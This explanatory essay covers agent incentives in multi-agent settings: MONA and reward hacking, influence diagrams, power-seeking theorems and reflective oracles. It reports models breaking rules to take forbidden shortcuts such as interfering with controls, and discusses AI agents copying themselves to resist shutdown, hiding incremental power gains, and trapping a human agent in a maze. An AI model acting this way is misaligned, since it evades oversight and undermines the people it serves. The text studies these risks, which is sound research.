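Farquhar and colleagues prove that an ordinary agent has an instrumental control incentive on the states and rewards of the step at which it acts and of every later step. A MONA agent has this incentive only on the current state, reward and approval. Its action still affects later states, but those states don't affect anything that training rewards the action for. In the test-writing experiment, the MONA agent scored lower than the ordinary one on the measured reward but did better when judged by high-quality tests that it hadn't written.

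The agent is still rewarded for approval, so training can still reward it for making a bad action look good. The method may also reduce performance somewhat, because the agent won't learn good strategies that the overseer can't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues also found that multi-step reward hacking can return if approval depends on outcomes. For example, if the firm behind the purchasing assistant approved of messages according to whether the customer later left a good review, a message could again affect the reward through later events, and the assistant would have a reason to influence the review.

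The MONA diagram represents the overseer as a fixed rule that turns actions into approval. A real overseer might notice that the agent's explanations have become suspiciously persuasive and start to discount them. Representing that response requires adding a second decision-maker to the diagram.

### A seller who learns from the query

A multi-agent influence diagram assigns each decision and each utility to a particular agent. Daphne Koller and Brian Milch introduced these diagrams as a compact way to write down and solve games. Hammond, Fox and colleagues point out in *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2021) that the diagrams also make it easy to see what each agent doesn't know, because an unknown variable has no arrow into that agent's decision.

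Suppose the purchasing assistant is now buying a monitor, which is worth either £100 or £60 to the user with equal probability. The seller sets a price, and the user buys if the monitor is worth at least that much. If we ignore the seller's costs, a price of £60 brings in £60 for certain, while a price of £100 brings in £100 half the time, or £50 on average. So without further information, the seller charges £60. The user then gains £40 half the time and nothing otherwise, or £20 on average.

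The assistant can also query the seller's recommendation tool. Doing so takes £5 off the user's marketplace subscription, whether or not they buy the monitor. But the query describes what the user needs, so the seller can use it to work out how much the monitor is worth to the user. For now, assume that the assistant doesn't know this value when it decides whether to send the query. The table gives the user's average gain in pounds.

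| | Seller always charges £60 | Seller uses what it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant sends the query | 25 | 5 |
| Assistant doesn't send it | 20 | 20 |

If the assistant treats the price as fixed, it expects the user to gain $20 + 5 = 25$ pounds and sends the query. The seller then charges £100 to a user who values the monitor at £100 and £60 to one who values it at £60. Either way, the user gains nothing on the monitor and gets only the £5. A policy of never sending the query would have given them £20.

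The assistant may have maximised expected utility correctly and still gone wrong because its diagram lacked an arrow. The query affects the user's gain only through the subscription in that diagram, so the path test rules out any incentive concerning the price. The correct diagram has another path, from the query to what the seller knows, then to the price and the user's gain. With this path included, the test allows for an incentive to influence what the seller knows. The test doesn't give the direction of that influence, so the arithmetic is needed to show that the assistant should keep the seller uninformed.

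Even a correct graph may not show whether the assistant has an incentive to conceal the user's needs, because that incentive comes from the seller's policy. If the law required the seller to charge everyone £60, a modeller might draw the same graph, but the assistant should send the query. Koller and Milch called one decision rule strategically relevant to another if a change in the first can make the second no longer optimal. The seller's pricing rule is strategically relevant to the assistant's choice, but the assistant's rule is not relevant to the seller's, since an assistant that doesn't know the value reveals nothing by keeping quiet. A modeller can therefore work backwards, finding the seller's best price in each situation and then the assistant's best choice.

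### When silence gives the value away

Working backwards stops being enough if the assistant learns the value before it chooses and the seller knows that it does.

The seller will never charge less than £60, because every buyer would pay that much. A user who values the monitor at £60 therefore gains nothing if the assistant stays quiet but gains £5 if it sends the query, so the assistant sends it. The seller can work this out. When it receives no query, it concludes that the user values the monitor at £100, so it charges £100. Silence now gains the £100 user nothing either, so the assistant sends the query every time, and the user gets £5 instead of £20.

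So learning the value costs the user £15 on average. A lone agent could avoid such a loss by ignoring what it had learned, but here that would work only if the seller believed the assistant was ignoring it. The loss arises only because the seller knows that the assistant has learned the value. If the seller assumed that the assistant knew nothing, it would still charge £60 when it received no query. The assistant could then send the query only for £60 users, and the average gain would be $0.5 \times 40 + 0.5 \times 5 = 22.5$. The same information would then be worth £2.50, at least until the seller noticed that every query came from a user with the lower value.

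Avi Pfeffer and Ya'akov Gal, whose work Hammond and colleagues build on, identified four "reasoning patterns" that can give an agent in such a diagram a reason to care about its decision, each with its own graphical test. All four can arise in this purchase:

- Direct effect: the query takes £5 off the subscription, regardless of what the seller does.
- Manipulation: the assistant changes what the seller stands to gain, for example by making a second order depend on the price of the first.
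- Revealing or denying information: an assistant that doesn't know the value decides whether the seller finds it out.
- Signalling: an assistant that does know the value gives something away by what it chooses, including by choosing to do nothing.

A lone agent can have only the first of these motives, because the others all depend on influencing another agent's decision. Outside observers can also misread them. A safety team might take the assistant's refusal to answer a harmless question about the user's needs as a malfunction or as secretiveness, when the assistant is protecting the user's £20.

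To get the £20 back, the assistant has to commit itself. If it is bound never to send the query, and the seller knows this, silence carries no information and the price stays at £60. The assistant could do slightly better by binding itself to send the query for one in three of the £60 users and never for the others. After silence, the chance that the monitor is worth £100 to the user would then be 60 per cent, so the seller would expect £60 from either price. If the seller still charged £60, the user's average gain would be about £20.83.

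Sellers have good reason to doubt an operator that merely says its assistant never sends the query, because the operator could secretly allow it for £60 users and secure £22.50 for as long as sellers believed the claim. It would be more convincing to remove the assistant's access to the tool in a way that sellers can check, or to have the assistant obtain a price before it asks the user how much the monitor is worth to them. Both are decisions for the operator, so a model of the assistant alone would leave out the only party able to solve the problem.

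### Changing the rules of a game that others are playing

A ban on the query would be an intervention, and in a game an intervention's effect depends on whether the other agents can adjust to it. A structural causal game is a causal graph with the decisions and utilities of several agents marked on it. Each variable other than the decisions is an exact function of its causes and its own random term, so we can calculate what would have happened if someone had acted differently. In *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) also give each agent's decision rule its own node. These nodes resemble the mechanism variables that Kenton and colleagues used to find agents, and arrows between them represent agents choosing their rules in response to one another's.

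The main example is a worker who may go to university before applying to a firm. The firm wants hard workers, but its hiring system detects only whether an applicant has a degree. Getting the job adds 5 to the worker's payoff, and getting a degree subtracts 1 if they are hard-working and 2 if they are lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, and it loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and 1 by turning a hard worker away.

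Suppose half of all workers are hard-working. If the firm knows nothing about an applicant, hiring them is worth $0.5 \times 3 - 0.5 \times 2 = 0.5$ to the firm, and rejecting them is worth $-0.5$. In one Nash equilibrium, the firm hires only graduates and everyone gets a degree, including lazy workers, who still come out 3 ahead. The degree is then a pure waste, because it no longer distinguishes hard-working applicants from lazy ones. In another, the firm hires everybody and nobody studies.

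Suppose the workers are in the first equilibrium and the government bans them from attending university. If the hiring system's rule stays the same, it rejects every applicant, and a hard worker's payoff falls from 4 to 0. If the firm learns of the ban and can choose a new rule, it hires everyone, and the same worker gets 5. A modeller calculates the first result by solving the original game and then applying the ban, and the second by applying the ban before solving the game. Hammond and colleagues note that this distinction is unnecessary in standard causal models, which contain no agents who adapt, and that standard game-theoretic models don't represent it explicitly.

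Changes to deployed agents often go through both stages, because sellers' agents take time to adjust to an updated assistant. A measurement made on the day of the update therefore reflects only the assistant's new behaviour, while one made a month later also reflects how the sellers' agents have responded.

The example also shows why a question may have no single answer. A ban that the firm knows about would make workers better off if they start in the first equilibrium, but not if they start in the second, where they already get 5. Hammond and colleagues therefore ask whether a statement is true in every equilibrium or in at least one. This is more honest than picking an equilibrium without saying so, though the answer is often less informative.

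Game theorists have ways of discarding implausible equilibria. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova, 2025) illustrates this with a country that threatens to retaliate if an adversary attacks. If the two sides choose simultaneously, there are two equilibria without randomisation. In one, the country is prepared to carry out its threat and the adversary holds back, and in the other, the country is bluffing and the adversary attacks. If the adversary can see whether the country has committed itself, there are three equilibria, but only one does not depend on a threat that nobody would have reason to carry out. In that equilibrium, the country commits itself and the adversary holds back.

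This refinement, subgame perfection, doesn't help with the hiring example. It examines smaller games within the larger one, and Hammond and colleagues point out that the hiring game has none, since the firm never learns what kind of worker it is dealing with. Many encounters between AI agents are probably similar, because neither agent can see the other's instructions.

All of this assumes that the modeller knows the graph. For a purchasing assistant, that means knowing what the seller's agent sees and what it is trying to achieve, which the seller has little reason to disclose. Experiments can fill some of these gaps. An operator could send the recommendation query for a random half of purchases and compare the prices, which would reveal the arrow missing from the assistant's first diagram. But a short trial can't show how sellers would interpret the absence of a query once they had noticed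 a change in the assistant's policy. Hammond and colleagues also assume that every agent knows the numbers in the game. They say that this assumption can be relaxed, but that doing so adds complexity, which they leave aside.

### From incentives to behaviour

An incentive is a fact about what would serve an agent's goal, and the agent may fail to act on it. Carey and colleagues describe incentive analysis as an imperfect way to predict behaviour, and say it assumes that the agent is "smart enough" to do what helps it. Applying the analysis to language models also assumes that the model is pursuing the goal in the diagram. A model given a task may also have learned to respect rules, which a diagram with task completion as its only utility leaves out.

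*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) measured how often models act on such an incentive. Each of its seven simulated office tasks had an official procedure and a shortcut that usually helped to get the job done. The shortcuts included taking extra resources and interfering with controls, which theorists have suggested would be useful for almost any goal. Each task had eight variants, which changed one or two conditions at a time. Ten models each attempted every variant of every task three times, for 1,680 runs in total.

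The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. This figure covers all eight variants, including two that permitted the shortcut and one that left the policy vague, so it isn't quite the rate at which the models broke rules. In the baseline variant, which forbade the shortcut and left the official procedure open, they took it in 4 runs out of 210. The table shows the rate for each variant.

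| Change to the task | Change in shortcut rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Official procedure blocked, shortcut still forbidden | +15.7 |
| Shortcut permitted | +6.2 |
| Policy on the shortcut left vague | +4.8 |
| Success described as critical | 0.0 |
| Shortcut permitted but no longer useful (compared with permitted and useful) | −7.6 |

The last row comes closest to an experimental test of the path criterion. Making the shortcut useless removes the path from it to task completion, and the rate of shortcut-taking fell from about 8 per cent to about half a per cent. So the models weren't taking shortcuts merely because they were allowed to.

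The first row shows that the criterion doesn't measure how much the shortcut helps. The shortcut can lead to success whether or not the official procedure works, so the criterion gives the same result in both variants. But the shortcut adds little when there is another way to finish the task, and a great deal when there isn't. When the procedure was blocked, models took the forbidden shortcut in 37 of 210 runs. That is a large increase, but they still didn't take it in more than four-fifths of these runs, and most often the task remained unfinished. Calling success critical made no difference, which suggests that the options available to the models mattered more than the pressure in the wording.

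Models given the same incentive behaved very differently. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro each took the shortcut in about 17 per cent of their runs and together accounted for two-thirds of all cases. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. Since the tasks were also identical, the difference must come from the models themselves or from how they worked with the scaffold.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users. In 74 of the 83 cases where a transcript review confirmed a shortcut aimed at the task, the model had tried the official procedure first, which looks more like improvisation after a setback than a plan to evade human control. In a few transcripts, models mentioned that they might be in a test, and the researchers can't rule out that other models suspected this without mentioning it. The blocked variant also depended on each task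 having a workable way around the block, so its rate may not carry over to other settings.

A small follow-up tested the two Gemini models on the three tasks with the most shortcuts, with the official procedure blocked. The models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Reminding them of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, as did giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck, which changed their options but not the rules. None of the tasks included a live user or another agent who could tighten the rules after seeing a shortcut, so the experiment measures how models respond to incentives when their surroundings don't react to what they do.

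## When does gaining resources and options still pay if others can push back?

The office tasks rest on the instrumental convergence thesis, the idea that extra resources and control help with almost any goal. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and keep their goals from being changed. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its usual form in 2012, defining a convergent goal as one that makes an agent more likely to succeed across a wide range of final goals and situations. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, notes that many proposed convergent goals, including survival, money and information, are ways of gaining power.

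The thesis is attractive because people can apply it while knowing very little about the agent. Someone who doesn't know what the user requested can still guess that the purchasing assistant would do better with a higher spending limit and more tools. In a network, it is doubtful that this holds across "a wide range of situations", because a higher spending limit, for example, is worth less if sellers can see it.

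### Power as average success

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned the idea into mathematics. Their setting is a Markov decision process, which has a finite set of states and fixed probabilities of moving between them, given what the agent does. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and write the formal version in capitals:

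$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is a probability distribution over reward functions, which stand for the goals the agent might have. $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the total reward an agent with reward function $R$ can expect if it starts in state $s$ and acts optimally. The discount rate $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The definition leaves out $R(s)$ because the agent doesn't control where it starts, and the fraction turns the total into an average per step. If the agent can only move to one final state and stay there, earning 0.8 at every step, the result for that goal is 0.8.

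If the rewards of the final states are independent draws from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, POWER is 1/2 when the agent can reach only one final state. It is 2/3 when the agent can choose between two, which is the average of the better of two draws, and $n/(n+1)$ when it can choose among $n$.

Turner and colleagues also prove that optimal policies tend to keep options open under certain conditions. For example, the assistant might have to choose between a private offer for one laptop and a marketplace with two others. There are six ways to assign a high, a middle and a low value to the three laptops. The private laptop is best in two of them, and a marketplace laptop is best in four. The proof generalises this count by showing that whenever a goal favours the narrower action, swapping the values of some outcomes produces a goal that favours the wider one. This requires the futures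 that follow the wider action to include a copy of those that follow the narrower one, with different states in the same roles. The agent must also have no other route to either set of futures.

Few environments meet these conditions exactly. If the agent optimises only its long-run average reward, a looser condition is enough, because only the states where it ends up matter. Shutdown is usually one end state among many, so most reward functions favour avoiding it. In the video game Pac-Man, staying alive is optimal under most reward functions, even though most of them don't resemble the game's own score.

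An action that leads to more POWER isn't always the better one. Turner and colleagues construct a case in which one move leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, yet the second move is optimal for two-thirds of goals. The more powerful state gives access to three final outcomes, and the other to just two of these. An agent whose favourite outcome is one of those two makes the second move, because going through the more powerful state would only delay it. The agent knows its own goal, even though the modeller doesn't, so it gains nothing from options it will never take.

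The theorems cover optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, and count every goal in a set of permutations equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers don't pick goals at random. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad argues that such results give little support to fears of catastrophe. J. Dmitri Gallow, who studies agents with randomly selected desires, finds some convergent goals but doesn't think power is one of them.

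Tarsney thinks the thesis is partly true but may not predict much, because two options often can't be ranked by power without knowing something about the agent's goals. Suppose there are ten laptops, and the assistant can have either a guaranteed choice between two of them or a coin toss that gives it a choice of all ten on heads and a random one on tails. If only one of the ten would suit the user, the coin toss succeeds 55 per cent of the time and the guaranteed choice 20 per cent. If nine would suit, the guaranteed choice always succeeds and the coin toss succeeds 95 per cent of the time.

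### When an extra option has a price

A Markov decision process doesn't represent how others might react when the agent gains an option. To see what this leaves out, suppose an assistant can buy from either of two sellers, and a free search tool would add a third. The value of each deal to the user is an independent, uniform draw between 0 and 1, and the assistant sees all the values before it buys. The tool raises the expected value of the best deal from 2/3 to 3/4.

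Now suppose a rival buyer's agent ignores ordinary assistants but treats any assistant with the tool as a threat and buys the deal that assistant ranks highest. The assistant is left with the second best of three deals, which is worth 1/2 on average, so acquiring the tool leaves the user 1/6 worse off.

| What the rival does | Without the tool | With the tool | Gain from the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
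| Nothing | 2/3 | 3/4 | +1/12 |
| Blocks the best deal if the assistant has the tool | 2/3 | 1/2 | −1/6 |
| Blocks a random deal if the assistant has the tool | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Blocks the best deal in any case | 1/3 | 1/2 | +1/6 |

If a rival blocks the best deal whether or not the assistant has the tool, the tool is twice as valuable as it would be with no rival. So whether options are worth acquiring depends on how likely an opponent is to react to the acquisition, not just on whether there is an opponent. If the rival blocks the best deal with probability $p$ once the assistant has the tool, and never blocks it otherwise, the user gets $3/4 - p/4$ on average with the tool. This is more than the 2/3 they would get without it only when $p$ is less than 1/3.

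The third row shows how much the rival relies on knowing what the assistant wants. If the rival has to guess which deal to block, the tool does no harm. An assistant that keeps its user's preferences private can therefore safely acquire more options than one that reveals them.

The rival reacts to the assistant having the tool, so leaving it unused doesn't help, just as ignoring the monitor's value doesn't help. To get back to 2/3, the assistant would have to give up the tool in a way the rival could see.

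### Power in games

A real rival has goals of its own and would choose its response accordingly. Stavrianos and Turner (2021), in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, extend the definition to games in which each player receives a goal at random and all players then act at once. Let $\sigma$ be the players' strategies, $t_i$ player $i$'s goal, $a_i$ its action and $a_{-i}$ the actions of the others. Then

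$$\mathrm{POWER}_i(\sigma) = \mathbb{E}_{t_i}\Big[\max_{a_i}\, \mathbb{E}\big[r_i(t_i, a_i, a_{-i})\big]\Big]$$

This is the best reward the player could expect, averaged over its possible goals, if everyone else stuck to their strategies.

Their theorem concerns constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add to the same total $c$. The sum of the players' POWER is at least $c$, and equals $c$ exactly when the strategies form a Nash equilibrium. Rock-paper-scissors shows why the sum can be larger. If a win scores 1, a draw 1/2 and a loss 0, then $c = 1$.

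| Strategies | Anna's POWER | Ben's POWER | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always play rock | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Anna always plays rock, Ben plays at random | 1/2 | 1 | 3/2 |
| Both play at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

In the first row, each player could win every round by switching to paper, so the sum counts a win for both. When Anna learns to play at random, moving from the second row to the third, she gains no POWER, but Ben can no longer exploit her. Stavrianos and Turner call the general pattern power-scarcity. Once every player in such a game is responding optimally, one can gain POWER only if another loses it.

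They prove this only for constant-sum games. A follow-up, *Game-theoretic Alignment in terms of Attainable Utility*, places these games at one extreme and games in which all players have the same payoff at the other. The assistant and a seller are between the two. Each pound off the price is a gain for the assistant and a loss for the seller, but both lose if they fail to agree on a deal that would have suited them.

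The definition includes other players but holds their strategies fixed when measuring what one player could achieve. Replying to a comment on the post, Turner mentions that this leaves out the advantage a player can gain by giving up options. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who tears off their steering wheel forces the other to swerve, and so wins by having fewer options. The assistant did the same in the monitor purchase by binding itself never to send a query. On his own site, Turner has since added a warning to Stavrianos and Turner's post that treating reward functions as an AI system's goals is a misconception, because rewards shape a system in training without necessarily becoming what it aims at.

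*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes that AI agents should aim, in moderation, to increase a measure of the long-term power of the humans around them, and suggests that this might be safer than giving agents a utility function to maximise directly. Such an agent would have a reason to avoid gains that reduced people's power, provided that the measure and its model of the world were accurate.

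### Two agents in a maze

Power-scarcity assumes that the players' goals conflict. Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, studied the case where the goals are unrelated. They simulated two agents, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI that learns much faster. They first trained the human agent in a fixed environment, separately for each of many randomly drawn goals. Then they froze its policies and trained the AI agent against them.

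The agents moved around a maze with 31 open cells, which gives $31 \times 31 = 961$ joint positions. Harris and Suo calculated both agents' POWER in every joint position and measured the correlation between the two agents' values. A negative correlation means positions that give one agent more POWER tend to give the other less. The agents' rewards had a correlation of zero.

| | Agents can share a cell | Agents can't share a cell |
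|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted agents ($\gamma = 0.1$) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted agents ($\gamma = 0.99$) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four correlations are negative, so unrelated goals were enough to produce competing interests over positions. Letting the agents physically block each other had opposite effects, depending on how far ahead they looked. Short-sighted agents both did worse when they were next to each other, so they shared an interest in keeping apart. With far-sighted agents, the AI had most POWER where it could trap the human agent in a dead-end corridor. Harris and Suo saw this advantage appear quite suddenly once $\gamma$ rose above about 0.9, though they report this only as an anecdote.

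Part of the conflict between the agents comes from how the simulation defines goals. It assigns rewards to joint positions, so each agent's reward depends on where the other is standing. This is why the agents competed even when they could walk through each other. If each agent's reward had depended only on its own cell, neither would have affected the other until they could block each other's way.

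A more serious limitation is that the human agent keeps the policy it learned before the AI agent was trained, even when that policy leads it into the corridor. A person who had been trapped once would presumably avoid the corridor or block the AI first. The simulation therefore estimates how much an agent can gain at the expense of someone who doesn't push back, but provides little evidence about what happens when they do.

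### What a network adds and takes away

Several features of a network reduce what an agent gains by taking control, including the agent's dependence on others. The firm behind the payment tool can block every purchase at once, so an assistant that misused the tool to raise its own spending limit could lose access to all its outcomes. Designers also have a reason to keep any single agent from becoming too important. Li and Dennis, in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, warn that training a team of agents only for success at its task can concentrate power, so that one member's failure or hostility could ruin the result for all of them. They argue for explicitly limiting this concentration.

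Reputation works more slowly. Suppose the assistant can save its user £40 by reserving a seller's entire stock so that nobody else can bid, but sellers then charge it £5 more for every later purchase. Reserving the stock saves the user money overall only if they make fewer than eight later purchases. This assumes that sellers recognise the assistant next time. If the operator can replace it with a fresh copy under another name, the user avoids the extra charge.

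The threat of retaliation can even affect an agent's goals. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), from Omohundro's Self-Aware Systems, suggests that criminal AI systems may agree to add law-abiding terms to their utility functions to avoid being locked up. An agent would normally resist such a change, since protecting its utility function is one of the drives Omohundro described. But it may accept the change if it could pursue the modified goal and not the original.

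Gaining resources is more worthwhile whenever rivals would otherwise take them, as in the last row of the table of blocked deals. If a rival is about to reserve the last good laptop, the assistant gains nothing by leaving it.

Networks also let agents use capabilities they lack. The assistant can't inspect a laptop or write a legal letter, but it can pay for services that can, so each extra pound of budget opens up more outcomes than it would if the assistant worked alone. An agent that can rent a tool cheaply also has less reason to take control of it.

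Allies make an agent harder to block. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* points out that a system can protect itself by making copies of itself or creating proxy agents that pursue its goals, preferably in many places so that losing one matters less. The original would usually still want to survive, because it can be surer of its own commitment to those goals than of the copies' or proxies' commitment.

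These effects can't simply be added up, since one action may trigger several of them. An assistant that starts ten copies becomes harder to shut down, but it may also alarm the payment firm, which could cut off all ten. Turner and colleagues wrote that they did not yet formally understand if, when or why agents that seek POWER tend to disempower others. The results for games and mazes partly answer this, but neither includes an opponent that sees an agent gaining power and decides how to respond.

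### Agents too strong to block

One could argue that pushback matters only to weak agents. If an agent can defeat any response, other agents are just part of its environment, and the single-agent theorems apply again. Tarsney gives this argument some support, concluding that instrumental convergence is more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

In the blocked-deal example, the reply works if the rival can block only the best of the $n$ deals the assistant can reach. The assistant then gets $(n-1)/(n+1)$ on average. With 100 deals, this is about 0.98, compared with 0.99 if nobody interfered. But suppose the opposition grows with the assistant's reach and blocks the best half of its deals. The assistant then gets less than 1/2 on average however many deals it can reach, so it would do better to keep its original two deals and face no opposition. The reply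 therefore holds only if the agent's reach grows faster than other agents' ability to obstruct it. That may be hard if its opponents can buy the same tools or run the same model.

Whether an assistant adds sellers one at a time or several at once also matters. With a single blocked deal, an assistant that starts with two deals is worse off with three or four, breaks even at five, and comes out ahead at six. So it has good reason to turn down one extra seller but accept four at once. If it can only add them one at a time, it may still do so, accepting early losses for a later gain, or it may try to hide the first few. Even if an agent has declined several small increases in its power, we can't safely conclude that it would decline a large one.

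Even an agent that nobody can stop has to take others into account. Although the AI agent in the maze was dominant by design, it had the most POWER when the human agent was in the wrong corridor. Single-agent mathematics applies here because the human agent's policy is fixed, but a modeller who left the human agent out of the environment would miss the AI agent's reason to head for the corridor.

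## What changes when other agents predict this one or run the same model?

The opponents considered so far react to what an agent does or to what it has acquired. An opponent may also predict what the agent will do. The rival buyer's copy of the purchasing assistant can do this easily because it runs the same model, and the assistant can predict the copy just as easily. Each must then account for the other's forecast in its own. If the two are similar enough, the assistant must also decide whether to treat its own choice as evidence of what the copy will choose.

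### Predicting a predictor

Two agents that simulate each other in full never finish, so learning looks more promising. Each agent could start with a list of policies the other might be following, give each one a probability, and update the probabilities as it watches the other play. In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that this works in infinitely repeated games if the players' beliefs contain a grain of truth, which here means that each player's list includes the other's actual policy. Players who respond optimally to such beliefs end up close to a Nash equilibrium.

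The list is hard to draw up. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma in which it can be done. Every policy on the list cooperates until a particular round or until the other player defects, and then defects for good, except that one policy never defects first. An agent that believes the other is following one of these policies does best to cooperate until it expects a defection soon, and then to defect. That policy is also on the list, so two such agents have a grain of truth about each other. But if the list also includes tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then repeats the other player's last move, the best response is no longer on it.

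Meulemans and colleagues explain that adding the missing policy doesn't solve the problem. If the assistant adds the copy's actual policy to its list, the assistant's beliefs change, and its best policy may become one that the copy hasn't listed. The copy then has to extend its list, which may change its policy too. The agents need a list that already contains the best responses of agents who use it. John Nachbar and others have proved that several desirable properties of such a list can't all hold at once.

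AIXI's list of possible environments leaves out a second AIXI for a similar reason. The list contains the environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, and this class includes AIXI's predictions but not its choices. Two AIXIs are therefore not guaranteed to learn to predict each other accurately or to approach an equilibrium, though they may still play well.

### An oracle that answers questions about itself

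In 2015 Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a solution using an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. In the theory of computation, an oracle is a black box that answers questions no program can answer. An ordinary oracle can't answer every question about machines that consult it, because such a machine could query the oracle about its own output and then output the opposite. A reflective oracle avoids this contradiction by sometimes answering at random.

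Each query names a machine $T$ that can toss coins and consult the oracle, an input $x$, and a fraction $p$. The question is whether $T$ outputs 1 on input $x$ with a probability greater than $p$. The oracle $O$ must satisfy

$$O(T,x,p) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } P(T \text{ outputs } 1 \mid x) > p \\ 0 & \text{if } P(T \text{ outputs } 0 \mid x) > 1-p \end{cases}$$

In every other case, the oracle may give either answer or choose between them at random. Suppose a machine queries the oracle about whether the machine itself will output 1 with probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Always answering yes would be wrong, and so would always answering no. If the oracle gives each answer with equal probability, the machine outputs 1 exactly half the time, which satisfies the conditions.

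Leike and colleagues use the oracle to build a list with a grain of truth:

1. The list contains every environment that a coin-tossing machine can compute with the oracle's help. If a machine might run forever without producing any output, the oracle fills in the missing probability.
2. The agent gives each environment a prior weight and averages their predictions. A machine with the oracle can compute this average too, so the agent's own model of the world is on the list.
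3. To choose between holding and raising, the agent considers a machine that outputs 1 with probability $(V(\text{hold}) - V(\text{raise}) + 1)/2$, where $V$ is the value of each action on a scale from 0 to 1. It asks the oracle whether this probability is above one half. If the answer is yes it holds, and otherwise it raises.
4. A machine with the oracle can therefore run the agent's whole policy. Environments that contain the agent are on the list, and other agents of the same kind give them a non-zero probability.

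The third step works because the oracle may give either answer when the two values being compared are equal. It therefore doesn't need to detect equality, which a program may never do if it compares the values by computing them ever more precisely.

Randomising in this way also produces the equilibria of game theory. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. If the oracle's answers made the first player always choose heads, the second would choose tails, and heads would then be the wrong choice for the first. The answers are consistent only if both players choose heads with probability one half, which is the game's Nash equilibrium. Leike and colleagues prove more generally that agents who know the environment and each other's policies play a Nash equilibrium, and would respond optimally even after moves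 that nobody actually makes.

A program can approximate a reflective oracle but cannot implement one exactly. Leike and colleagues' program tries rounded answers to the first few queries, checks them by running the queried machines for a limited time, and backtracks when it finds a contradiction. Its answers eventually get arbitrarily close to those of a true reflective oracle, though nobody can tell when they are close enough. Leike and colleagues call the solution purely theoretical.

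A grain of truth also doesn't ensure good play when agents have to learn what game they are in. In another of their examples, two agents play matching pennies without knowing the rules. One repeats heads, heads, tails, and the other always shows heads. Each starts out almost certain that if it departs from its pattern, it will never earn anything again. Either could win every round by changing its play, but neither tries, so neither learns that its belief is wrong. Agents avoid this problem if they use Thompson sampling. They pick a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and act on it for a while. Leike and colleagues prove that such agents approach an equilibrium.

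These agents form beliefs about their surroundings but not about themselves. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses the same machinery to construct an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy. Demski and Garrabrant consider reflective oracles a very general solution to the grain-of-truth problem, but they see major limitations in agents built on them.

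### Agents that learn from their own choices

Meulemans and colleagues go further and put the agent inside the world it has beliefs about. They define a universe $\lambda$ as a rule that gives probabilities for the agent's actions as well as its percepts. An embedded Bayesian agent gives each universe a weight $w$ and updates the weights twice in every cycle:

$$w(\lambda \mid h,a) = w(\lambda \mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a \mid h)}{\rho(a \mid h)}, \qquad w(\lambda \mid h,a,e) = w(\lambda \mid h,a)\,\frac{\lambda(e \mid h,a)}{\rho(e \mid h,a)}$$

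Here $h$ is the history, $a$ the action, $e$ the percept and $\rho$ the weighted average of all the universes' predictions. An ordinary Bayesian agent updates only on percepts, while an embedded one also updates on its own action. If the assistant raises its offer, it assigns more probability to universes in which this model tends to raise, and in many of those the copy raises too.

$\rho(a \mid h)$ is the agent's forecast of its own next action. An agent can plan with it by looking one step ahead and assuming it will behave as forecast from then on. Once the agent has learned that it always makes this one-step improvement on the forecast, the forecast includes those improvements, so the agent in effect looks further ahead. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such agents approach full long-term planning under an extra condition, but show that AIXI's simplicity-weighted prior does not meet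 it. The condition isn't needed if the agent deliberately lengthens its planning horizon over time.

Functional similarity is a statistical or algorithmic dependence between agents' policies. It can arise because the agents have a common origin, like two instances of one model, or because they have separately found the same solution to a problem. If a universe combines the policy $\pi$ with the environment $\nu$, which includes the other agents, its degree of functional similarity is

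$$S(\lambda) = \log \frac{w(\lambda)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}$$

Suppose the assistant thinks that it and the copy are each equally likely to be a holder or a raiser, with a 90 per cent chance that they are the same type. The universe in which both hold then has a weight of 0.45. Its weight would be 0.25 if the two policies were independent, so its degree of similarity is $\log_2(0.45/0.25)$, or about 0.85 bits. If the degree of similarity is zero for every universe, an embedded agent behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian one, so any difference in behaviour comes from the embedded agent's beliefs about similarity.

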